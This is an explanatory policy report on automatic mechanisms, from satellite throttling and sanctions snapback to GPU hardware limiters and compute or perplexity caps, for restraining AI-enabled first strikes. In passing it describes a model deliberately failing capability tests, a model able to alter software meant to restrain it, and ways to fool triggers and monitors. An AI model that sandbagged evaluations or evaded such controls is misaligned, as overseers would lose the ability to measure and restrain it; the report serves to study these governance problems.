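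Musk said any limits on Starshield were up to the American government. He later acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled the civilian Starlink service (CBS News, *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*, 2026) and accused Ukraine of breaching the service's terms by using it for attacks. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 24 October that both services were back to their earlier speeds. By 12 November the cap on Starshield had returned (Zoria, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, 2026). Zelensky said SpaceX denied any restriction and blamed a technical issue. It was still unclear on 2 December who had capped Starshield (Vivdych, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, 2026).

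The cap also affected defence, because a speed limit applies to interceptor drones as well as attack drones. Zelensky said interceptors lose their connection above 100 miles per hour, so they cannot catch Russia's jet-powered drones. An analyst quoted in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) thought the cap mainly damaged Ukraine's ability to protect civilians, not its ability to fight.

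For a commitment between states, the autumn dispute is more instructive than the February success. Whoever controls the service can change the threshold remotely, for any reason, without telling the user. Ukraine could not tell whether the cause was a government order, a company policy or a fault. A rival relying on an automatic mechanism would need a threshold that nobody could change alone and a way to find out why the mechanism had activated.

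### The Iran sanctions snapback

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, attached an automatic legal penalty to a promise. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and rigorous inspections, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, explains how the sanctions could "snap back":

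1. A participant in the agreement notifies the Council that it believes another participant is in significant breach.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return.

A permanent member of the Council can normally use its veto to protect a friendly state from sanctions. Under this procedure, the sanctions returned if the Council did nothing, so a veto could only help to restore them. Sedehi calls this a reverse veto. It let Russia and China accept the agreement while giving up in advance their usual means of shielding Iran.

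The United States was the first to try to use the Iran nuclear deal's "snapback" mechanism for restoring UN sanctions, in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other Security Council members replied that a country that had left was no longer a participant and could not trigger the snapback. The United States declared the sanctions restored, but almost all other countries acted as they had before.

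Britain, France and Germany, which were still participants, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, shortly before Resolution 2231 was due to expire in October. On 19 September, the Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. A week later, China and Russia proposed a six-month extension, which received four votes in favour and nine against, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The UN Secretariat regards the sanctions as having been back in force since 27 September.

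Russia, China and Iran disagree. They argue that the notification was void because the Europeans had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure, which runs through a joint commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had earlier used the same argument against Iran, when it cut back its commitments without completing that procedure. According to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, China and Russia also said that the Europeans had lost the right to invoke the resolution by failing to meet their own obligations. On this view, the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended for good.

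The disagreement has weakened the penalty without cancelling it. Any state can now cite the UN sanctions when it restricts trade with Iran. But the committee that oversees them works by consensus, so Russia and China can stop it from adding names to the sanctions list, investigating violations or agreeing on an agenda. They can also stop the Council from re-creating the panel of experts that used to gather evidence. At a Council meeting in June 2026, the permanent members were still arguing about whether the sanctions existed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The Council had to vote on whether to hold that meeting.

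So the drafters had ensured that no veto could block the trigger, but states could still block the penalty by refusing to enforce it. A device that cut the power to a data centre would close that gap because it would need no one's cooperation, but it would also remove a safeguard. If snapback had worked through a switch on Iranian machines, an American claim that almost nobody accepted might have set it off in 2020, and Iran would have suffered the full penalty in 2025 while states were still disputing the procedure.

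Snapback didn't keep Iran to the agreement either. The United States withdrew in 2018 and imposed its own sanctions, and Iran began reducing its commitments about a year later. By then Iran was getting little of the economic benefit it would lose under snapback. The threat of losing a benefit deters only while the benefit continues, and in this case one of the other parties could stop it.

### Whom the limits bound and how long they lasted

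| Precedent | Trigger | What it reduces | Who checks | Whom it binds | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon locks | No valid code | Ability to arm the weapon | Owning government | Officers, allies, thieves | No known unauthorised use |
| Expiring mines | Time since arming | The mine itself | States report on themselves | Owning state | More failures in the field than in tests |
| Navigation receivers | Speed and altitude | Position readings | Export officials, before sale | Customers | Decades old; slower weapons unaffected |
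| Lite Hash Rate cards | Signs of Ethereum mining | Mining speed, by about half | Nvidia's software and chip | Customers | Fully beaten in about a year |
| Starlink limits | Speed of the terminal | Connection | SpaceX | Users on both sides | Disrupted Russian drones, later Ukrainian ones |
| Iran snapback | A participant's complaint | Sanctions relief | Security Council | Iran | Used in 2025; validity disputed |

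In four of the six cases, the limit restrained a customer or a subordinate. The party that set the limit was not the one that wanted to escape it, and could keep improving the limit or replace it, as Nvidia and SpaceX both did. If a state restrains itself and its aims later change, the government that wants to remove the device will also own it and employ the engineers who understand it.

Only the mines and the snapback bound the party that had made the promise. Patell and Guest distinguish signals that work through costs from "foreclosure guarantees", which make an attack difficult or impossible. A dead battery removes the option of using the mine, whereas the snapback leaves a state free to break its promise but penalizes it for doing so. The mines' guarantee was technically more dependable, but it covered something that armies could easily do without. Iran put much more at stake, but it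 was the weaker party in a bargain, not a leading state giving up an advantage. Neither case is close to that of a powerful state giving a rival some control over its most valuable machines.

In this small group, simple physical triggers lasted longer than attempts to recognise what a device was being used for. A battery's life and a receiver's speed have served as limits for decades, while the test for cryptocurrency mining lasted about a year. The comparison is not fair, though, because miners made money every day from defeating the limiter, and hardly anyone who owns a GPS receiver needs it to work at 1,000 knots.

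In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre find that states at war have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. One exception is the ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far even though it covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on power. They also argue that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, which may explain the laser ban's success better than its wording does.

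A state can obey a precise physical rule and still do what the rule was meant to prevent. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable. Similarly, the speed limit on navigation receivers does not stop slow drones.

This matters for AI because whether an attack is a first strike depends on its purpose, which no sensor measures directly. A designer who wants a simple trigger has to choose something measurable that usually accompanies a first strike, and accept that an attacker may avoid it and that innocent activity may set off the trigger.

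## What should set the mechanism off?

Some possible triggers require much more judgement than others. Radar can detect a missile launch, but it can't establish whether the launch started a war or was a response to an attack.

| Trigger | What sensors must detect | What the decision rule must settle |
|---|---|---|
| First strike | Launches, explosions, intrusions into networks | Who attacked, why, and whether it was a response |
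| Location | Position of a weapon or chip | Whether it is inside an agreed area |
| Military use | The work a chip is doing | What the work is for |
| Training computation | Number of operations performed | Which operations belong to the same model |
| Measured capability | Test results | Whether the results show all that the system can do |
| Tampering | Damage to a protective enclosure | Very little |

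### Active shields

The idea of a weapon that can tell attack from defence dates back at least to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's 1986 book, which is mainly about nanotechnology. Drexler observed that defenders had always needed weapons that were also useful to attackers, and argued that better technology could separate defence from attack. He called the result an active shield, which senses and assesses what is happening and acts only if the assessment meets a set condition.

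Drexler's example is a defence system in space that detects a thousand missiles taking off, classifies the launch as an attempted first strike, and tries to destroy them. If the system fires only at massed missiles, its owner cannot use it to attack anyone or to blockade space. Drexler thought it would be even better if the system could not tell one side's missiles from the other's, because it would then also shoot down a first strike by its owner.

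A shield can still help an attacker. A state that had destroyed most of its enemy's missiles on the ground might count on its shield to stop the few remaining. Drexler's condition partly deals with this, because the system would let through a few surviving missiles that didn't amount to a massed launch. But it would also let through a small first strike and do nothing about an attack that used no missiles.

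Patell and Guest class active shields as foreclosure guarantees and point out that such a guarantee does not have to be complete. Rivals have less reason to fear a state if its weapons would probably succeed in defence but probably fail in a first strike.

Drawing on an appendix (B.2.4.2) to Ben Garfinkel's 2024 Oxford thesis, *Growth and Peace*, Patell and Guest set out what would make such a shield reassuring:

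- Rivals must be confident that the weapon really is a shield, that its owner cannot remove the limits, and that the owner is not building unrestricted replacements.
- Shields must make up a large enough part of the arsenal, since the owner could otherwise attack with the rest.
- Both sides must find it difficult to deceive the shield about whether an attack has happened.

The owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock the shield and then use it for a first strike, or an enemy might hide a real attack so that the shield stays locked. If a machine-learning model judges whether an attack is under way, it has to be right even when someone has designed its inputs to fool it. Current models are vulnerable to such inputs, and Patell and Guest note that some experts expect this to continue unless researchers make a focused effort to fix it.

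### The same lock in reverse

An automatic degradation mechanism could use the same sensors and locks as an active shield, with the logic inverted.

| | Active shield | Automatic degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal state | Locked | Working |
| What changes it | Evidence that an enemy has attacked | Evidence that the owner has attacked |
| How the owner could cheat | Fake an enemy attack | Hide its own attack |
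| How an enemy could cheat | Hide its attack | Fake an attack by the owner |

To catch a state defenceless, an enemy must hide an event if the state relies on a shield, but fake one if it relies on a degradation mechanism. Patell and Guest argue that the difficulty of each depends on the type of evidence. Hiding an event can be as simple as jamming the channel that would have reported it. Faking one is harder if the mechanism accepts only digitally signed messages, because the enemy would have to forge a signature, steal a key, or trick an authorised sensor into signing a false report.

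Faking an event may be easier than hiding one from physical sensors such as radar or seismometers. Anyone with enough explosives can make the ground shake, but a large explosion is difficult to hide from every seismometer in range. Similarly, a cheap reflector can look like an aircraft on radar, whereas hiding a real aircraft requires an expensive design. A degradation mechanism that relied on such sensors would be relatively hard for its owner to escape but relatively easy for an enemy to set off.

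The designer also has to decide how the mechanism should respond when a sensor stops reporting. If it ignores the missing reports, the owner can escape the penalty by cutting the sensor's cable before attacking. If it treats them as evidence of an attack, an enemy can set it off by jamming the sensor's signal, without having to forge a report. Digital signatures don't help here because they show only that a message is genuine, not why one is missing.

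### Attack or defence?

Even without deception, an attack may be hard to classify. Aarne and Petrie ask which strikes on an enemy's weapons inside its territory should still count as defensive. Suppose a state bombs missile sites and says that the enemy was about to launch. Sensors would record the same explosions whether that claim was correct, mistaken or invented.

Aarne and Petrie hope that the distinction between offence and defence becomes clear in extreme cases, since a state cannot plausibly describe conquering another country as defence. But a mechanism meant to weaken an attack would have to act in the first minutes or hours, long before anyone could tell whether the attacker intended conquest.

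Governments can also argue about what counts as defence. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as helping another country to defend itself. A future government could justify a first strike with AI in the same way. Any self-defence exception in the agreed condition would therefore have to specify whether it covered defending an ally.

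Precise wording also creates loopholes. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 US bill, would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts. Its definition covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. Patell and Guest point out that a first strike with AI-based weapons might involve no human troops and end much sooner. A trigger that copied this definition would miss such a strike, which is the attack rivals fear most.

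Covert attacks are even harder to use as an agreed trigger, because someone would have to identify an attacker that is hiding its role. American law defines covert action partly by the government's intention to keep its role from being apparent. Investigators may need weeks or months to identify who launched a cyberattack, and the computers used to launch it would keep working in the meantime.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weapon itself could judge whether a mission is offensive. A drone controlled by a large language model, or by some successor to that technology, might understand the ordinary concepts of offence and defence. Its owner could train it to refuse offensive missions, and other states could verify the training. Aarne and Petrie consider this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. Even if the training worked, the drone would depend on its operators for most of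 its information about the war, and they could falsely tell it that an invasion had begun.

### Where a system is

Patell and Guest think a mechanism with a narrower trigger condition may be easier to agree on and harder to deceive. With geofencing, which restricts a system to certain places, the device only has to determine its location. Their example is an American intercontinental missile (the Minuteman III) that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace.

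This example also shows that a simple rule can block defensive uses along with offensive ones. A missile that cannot enter the adversary's airspace is as useless for retaliation as for a first strike, so a state that relied on such missiles would lose its deterrent. Geofencing suits weapons that defenders need only at home, such as interceptors or short-range drones. It cannot prevent cyberattacks, because the attacking computers never have to leave their owner's territory.

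Location is easier to judge than intention, but an enemy can still fake it. Satellite-navigation signals are weak, and a stronger transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. An enemy might make an interceptor's navigation system place it across the border when it was still over its own country.

For chips in data centres, Aarne and Petrie describe a lock that depends on a trusted "landmark" server. The chip locks unless it can show that it is close to the server, for example by exchanging timed messages with it. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the server gets a reply within a millisecond, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away, since the messages must travel both ways. The owner cannot make a distant chip seem near, because no reply can travel faster than light. To cheat, the owner would need to extract the chip's secret key and use it in another device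 beside the server. An enemy could do harm more easily, by slowing the network until a chip that had never moved failed the test.

### What a system is for

A mechanism might instead respond to military use. Aarne and Petrie consider whether a chip could lock itself on detecting that it was operating a military drone. They conclude that it would be quite difficult for a chip to determine even that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. The chip receives images and sends steering commands, which can be almost the same in both cases.

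Software can recognise some broad types of work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy the chips were. But training a military model can look just like training a civilian one. The accuracy figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who disguise their work, as a state trying to escape a penalty would have every reason to do.

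Banning a particular input is more practical than banning a purpose. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might detect and block training on certain kinds of dangerous biological data. States could also fit the mechanism to every chip in known military data centres, so that no chip would have to recognise military work. The owner might then move that work to civilian data centres, so the rival would want some assurance about those as well.

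### How much computation is too much?

A cap on capability can be triggered without anyone having to judge an act of war. The simplest trigger is the total computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents. A degradation mechanism could use the same kind of threshold and refuse further work once it is passed.

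A fixed threshold for training computation goes out of date. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. As developers use more, a threshold that once caught only a few exceptional models starts to catch many ordinary ones. For this reason, some researchers have recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

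Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would permit a model as capable as one that needed 8 × 10²⁶ when the states agreed on the limit.

Recent models suggest that this is a serious problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A cap at 10²⁶ would not have stopped these models. Some of them advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

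A cap on training could even speed up the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with plenty of chips could use the ones it isn't allowed to train on to run AI research assistants, which would look for better algorithms. Those algorithms would produce better assistants within the same cap. States could regularly lower the cap to compensate, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and the developers who know most about this have commercial and military reasons to keep what they know secret.

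Counting the operations is also hard. Existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, Ansari notes, and no government has an independent technical way to check them. A developer might divide training among several data centres, adapt an existing model, or train a small model to imitate a larger one. Power meters give an outsider a rough check. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a constant 150 kilowatts. But a meter cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation that uses as much electricity.

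### Measuring what a model can do

A cap on measured capability would still work as algorithms improve. One way to measure capability is to combine many tests into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a statistical method that puts models' ability and tests' difficulty on the same scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests, so not every model has to take every test.

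Tests like these suit a developer who wants to show how good a model is. Under a cap, the developer would want a low score, and failing a test on purpose is much easier than passing one by cheating. Aarne and Petrie expect tests that resist deliberate failure to be quite difficult to build. They add that even with a perfect cap on each model, a country with more chips could gain an advantage by running more copies.

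Difficult tests are also scarce. A cap requires evidence that a model is below the limit, and a test can't provide that evidence once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that AI companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some level. It suggests using unsolved problems as tests. Solving one would show that a model has a certain ability, but failing would be only weak evidence that the model lacks that ability, particularly if its owner wanted it to fail.

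### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared limits based on perplexity, a measure that avoids some of these problems (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and better models have lower perplexity. Models read text in fragments, each a word or part of one, and assign a probability to every possible next fragment. Suppose a model gave the three fragments that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options.

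Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the models that began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Because such a small change in perplexity can accompany a very large change in what models can do, negotiators would have to set a limit precisely.

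Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and Brockman then took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) quotes their call for "evolving limits" and dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are none. That is harsh, since each step would depend on demonstrated safeguards. However, an automatic mechanism could not apply the principle until someone turned it into a number.

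Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

Loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, which can make it much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

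Kaplan also argued that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could change its training methods so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. This objection would be even more serious between states, because a government trying to hide a military programme would have more to gain than a company.

Finally, a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in the environments it uses for this training contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposed tracking loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to game than loss alone, but a decision rule would have to specify what to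 do when the measures conflicted.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable either, since each company measures loss on its own code. A treaty would need a common text and method for measuring loss, and probably someone other than the developer to apply them. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays mention no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's discusses outside evaluators.

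Neither text describes an automatic degradation mechanism, since nothing in either would slow or lock a system that had crossed the limit. Still, a processor could calculate the perplexity of a fixed text without interpreting anyone's intentions, which is a property that a trigger needs.

### Signs of tampering

Tampering with the hardware could also set the mechanism off. Aarne and Petrie want FlexHEG processors to disable themselves if someone tries to break into the enclosure around them. They suggest testing this response on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand.

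A tamper trigger needs hardly any judgement, because the device can respond to every breach as if it were an attack. Accidental breaches would also set it off, so a careless repair could destroy an expensive chip. An enemy could set it off deliberately, though that would usually mean getting inside the data centre. The owner has much better access and can practise on spare devices until it finds a way in that the sensors miss.

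However, a state could start a war without tampering with the enclosure. This trigger is therefore useful mainly for protecting another trigger, such as a limit on computation, from an owner that wants to remove it.

### Bargaining for a trigger one can deceive

Patell and Guest warn that each side has an incentive to argue for conditions that it secretly knows how to manipulate. The owner of a degradation mechanism would want the trigger to depend on evidence it could hide. If its plans for a first strike relied on cyberattacks, it could seem generous by offering to let its rival put seismometers beside every missile silo. The rival would prefer evidence it could fake, perhaps from sensors on its own territory, where it controls what happens around them. Both could give respectable technical reasons for their choice.

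If the owner quickly accepts a trigger, the rival may suspect that the owner has found a way around it. The rival can't learn much from a refusal either, because an honest owner would also reject a trigger that an enemy could fake. The two sides might therefore fail to agree even if both wanted the mechanism and a sound trigger existed.

The owner and its rival could compromise by using two sensors, one preferred by each side, but the result would depend on the rule for combining their reports. Suppose the owner can hide an attack from sensor A, and the rival can make sensor B report an attack that never happened. If the mechanism fires only when both sensors report an attack, the owner can keep it from firing by hiding the attack from A. If one report is enough, the rival can disable the owner's systems by triggering a false report from B.

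The two governments could let their engineers try to fool a prototype before signing an agreement. This would expose the obvious weaknesses, but each side would want to save its best trick for a war. A simple condition such as location leaves less room for hidden tricks, and Patell and Guest expect it to be relatively easy to agree on. The states might therefore settle on a trigger that cannot detect a cyberattack, even if that is the attack one of them fears most.

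## How could a chip slow itself down?

When triggered, the switch in Patell and Guest's toy example would cut the power to whole data centres. A mechanism inside the chip could be less drastic and harder for the owner to remove. The most detailed design comes from a July 2026 Princeton University study by Ma and Forzani. It covers graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models, and works out how they could slow down AI work while leaving most other work alone.

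The limits are built into hardware because a capable model runs on the same machine as the software meant to restrain it, and might be able to change that software. The hardware limits have no software controls, so a program could notice that the chip had slowed down but could not reverse it.

### What the chip does when it runs a model

A GPU does its calculations on many small processors called cores. The Nvidia A100, the chip in the Princeton study, has 108 of them. Each core has a small, very fast store called shared memory. All the cores use a larger store, the L2 cache, which keeps copies of recently used data. The model sits in main memory, which is much bigger and slower. A core cannot work on a number until it arrives, so restricting the flow of data slows the calculation even if the cores are unchanged.

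A language model runs in two phases that strain different parts of the chip, as the Google researchers Ma and Patterson (2026) describe in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. In prefill, the chip reads the prompt and processes all its fragments of text at once. It can apply each piece of the model it fetches to thousands of fragments before it needs the next piece, so the speed of arithmetic is often the limit. In decode, the chip writes the reply one fragment at a time, because each fragment depends on the one before. It has to fetch the model's data again for every step, so the cores spend much of their time waiting for memory.

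Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, spend a larger share of their time in decode than other models do, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026). Training is more like prefill, because it also processes many fragments at once.

### Four ways to slow it

Ma and Forzani compared ten possible limits and designed circuits for four of them.

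The first limiter reduces the usable part of the L2 cache. The cache sorts data into groups, each with 16 slots called ways. When new data arrives at a full group, the chip overwrites something it has not used recently. The limiter adds a mask that keeps new data out of some of the ways. At the strictest setting, only two of the 16 stay open, so the chip often discards data it will soon need and has to fetch it again from main memory. Some Intel processors already have a similar feature, which stops one program from crowding another out of the cache.

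Another limiter adds latency by holding each request at the entrance to the L2 cache for a set number of clock cycles. During prefill the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait, but during decode they have very little, so the delay lengthens the whole job.

The cache can also respond less often. A counter issues one credit every few cycles, and the cache can send a response only when it has a credit. At the slowest setting, it sends at most one response every eight cycles.

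The remaining limiter works inside each core. Shared memory has 32 sections, or banks, each of which can normally serve one access per cycle. The limiter puts the banks into groups and lets only one bank in each group respond at a time. With four groups, the core gets at most four accesses per cycle instead of 32. A chip could apply this limit to only some of its cores.

Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network would have reduced prefill speed even more, by 87 per cent, but it slows everything else on the chip too. Ma and Forzani also rejected reducing the number of groups in the cache because the results were erratic. A larger reduction sometimes had less effect than a smaller one.

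### Results from a simulated chip

The researchers simulated a chip using Accel-Sim, which models a GPU cycle by cycle, configured to resemble an A100. Their main tests were matrix multiplications, the arithmetic that takes up most of a language model's running time, in the sizes used by three openly available models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They reduced each resource in steps to an eighth of its normal level, or raised the delay to eight times normal. The table gives the results at the deepest setting. A loss of 80 per cent means the same work takes five times as long.

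| Limiter | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cache ways | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 57 microseconds |
| Added cache latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not measured in this way |
| Cap on cache responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 3.5 to 5 microseconds |
| Fewer memory ports | 63% | 17% | None | About 3.5 microseconds |

No single limiter is enough. If a job takes one second of prefill and nine of decode, closing cache ways would stretch the total from 10 seconds to about 14, adding latency would stretch it to about 46, and doing both would stretch it to about 50. An operator could also weaken the latency limiter by handling more requests together. Ma and Forzani found that it works well when the chip processes 128 fragments at a time, but loses its effect somewhere between 500 and 1,000. Beyond that point, the limiters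 that suit prefill become the effective ones. A mechanism meant to withstand a determined user would therefore need both types of limiter on every chip, particularly because operators often run the two phases on different servers.

Combining limiters usually slows a chip by less than the product of their separate slowdowns, because once one bottleneck limits speed, the other has less effect. Some combinations slow it by more. For example, closing cache ways sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well hurts prefill more than the two separate slowdowns would suggest.

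The added circuitry is tiny. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit. Even at 30 transistors each, all the added flip-flops would use fewer than a million of the A100's 54 billion transistors. The figure for the latency limiter is probably too low, though, because it includes room for only one delayed request in each section of the cache. Holding several, so that they don't queue behind one another, would take more space.

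All four limiters switch on within a single cycle but take longer to reach full effect. Closing cache ways takes longest, about 80,000 cycles, because the chip can still read old data in the closed ways until the program moves on to something else. The study mistakenly gives this as roughly 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 megahertz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds, around a thousandth of that. The difference hardly matters for a commitment between states, because deciding whether a first strike has happened would take far longer than either length of time.

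### How far to trust the numbers

*Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, a 2025 study, compared the simulator Accel-Sim with a real card of the same generation as the A100 and found that the simulator's estimate of running time was wrong by 100 per cent or more on 10 of 143 test programs. Ma and Forzani compare a throttled chip with an unthrottled one in the same simulator, so some of the errors should cancel out. Errors in simulating the cache or memory would not, because those are the parts the limiters restrict.

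More importantly, the results may not apply to chips newer than the A100, which dates from 2020. Ma and Forzani expect the trends to hold because all GPUs depend on a similar hierarchy of memories, but they did not simulate a newer chip. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older version of Accel-Sim was off by 46 per cent on matrix multiplications for the H100, the A100's successor, because it cannot represent several of the H100's new features.

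Two of their own simulations suggest that newer chips may be harder to throttle through the cache. The H100 can fetch a block of data once and broadcast it to several cores, so it needs fewer responses from the L2 cache. It also splits the cache into two parts that hold duplicate copies of some data, which leaves less room for everything else. When Pan and colleagues compared this with an imaginary undivided cache, the split caused 20 per cent more failed look-ups but did not slow the attention step, the part of prefill they tested. The split removes much less space than closing 14 ways out of 16, and attention usually takes less time than the matrix multiplications. So the finding doesn't contradict the Princeton result, but engineers would have to measure the effect again for each generation of chip before a treaty could rely on a figure like 80 per cent.

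*The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), a thesis by one of the Princeton study's co-authors, takes one limiter a step beyond this kind of simulation. It implements the limit on shared memory in a hardware description language, which engineers use to specify a circuit before manufacture.

### Throttling compared with shutdown

The argument for throttling a chip rather than shutting it down depends partly on sparing other work. Ma and Forzani ran six ordinary GPU programs on the throttled chip, including scientific calculations, graphics and format conversion. The three cache limiters slowed all six much less than they slowed the language model. Limiting memory ports was nearly as selective, but it also slowed a physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores slowed almost everything. The six programs were samples from Nvidia's software kit, run with default settings,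 so they are only a rough guide to what a hospital or weather service would experience.

Throttling also allows a graded response. The design has eight settings, and a decision rule could tie each one to a level of evidence. Suspicious but ambiguous sensor readings might cut the chips to half speed, and confirmation might cut them to the lowest setting. Ma and Forzani want this flexibility because nobody can reliably tell whether a model's intentions are dangerous. It would also suit states, because evidence about who attacked whom tends to arrive bit by bit. But as the earlier game implies, a lighter penalty deters less, and a state that expected only the half-speed setting might accept the slowdown and attack anyway.

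A shutdown is easier to observe than a slowdown. A data centre with no power is dark and cool, which a rival might be able to confirm from outside. A throttled data centre keeps drawing electricity and may look like one with a light workload.

Throttling only partly avoids the single point of failure that Ma and Forzani see in shutdown. A forged command would do less damage, but it could still slow every chip that accepted it. Nvidia makes the same objection to all built-in kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argues that they violate basic principles of cybersecurity. It would probably object to a remotely triggered throttle on similar grounds, and the Princeton design needs manufacturers like Nvidia to adopt it.

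### Does slower mean less dangerous?

Ma and Forzani treat an AI system's capability as a combination of how good its output is and how fast it produces it. On this view, throttling works whether the user waits longer or switches to a weaker model, because waiting gives people time to investigate and respond, and a weaker model is less of a threat.

The delay matters most when the attacker has little time. If an AI system needs an hour to find its way through a network and defenders would notice it after two, a fivefold slowdown means they notice it before it finishes. If they would take a month to notice, the intrusion would still succeed.

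How much a slower chip reduces an AI system's ability under a deadline depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading models different limits on how much text they could read and write while working on a problem. A slower chip has a similar effect when time is limited, because the model gets through less text. On very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens (fragments of text) added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large limit added only 0.3 points. On hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

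These results give throttling some support where it matters most, because cyberattacks are a likely part of an AI-enabled first strike. But they suggest that ability falls much less than speed does. Cutting the amount of text tenfold lowered mathematics scores by an average of 12 points, though that average comes from only 12 problems and the effect varied widely between models.

An owner with many chips can also make up for the slowdown by using more of them. If a state throttles 10,000 chips to a fifth of their speed, together they still do the work of 2,000. To make up the loss, it would need 40,000 more throttled chips, or 8,000 that the mechanism didn't cover. A leading AI power might have that many to spare, or could take them from civilian work. Spare and unregistered chips are mainly a problem for verification, but even if the mechanism covered every chip, the owner would still have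 a fifth of a very large amount of computing power.

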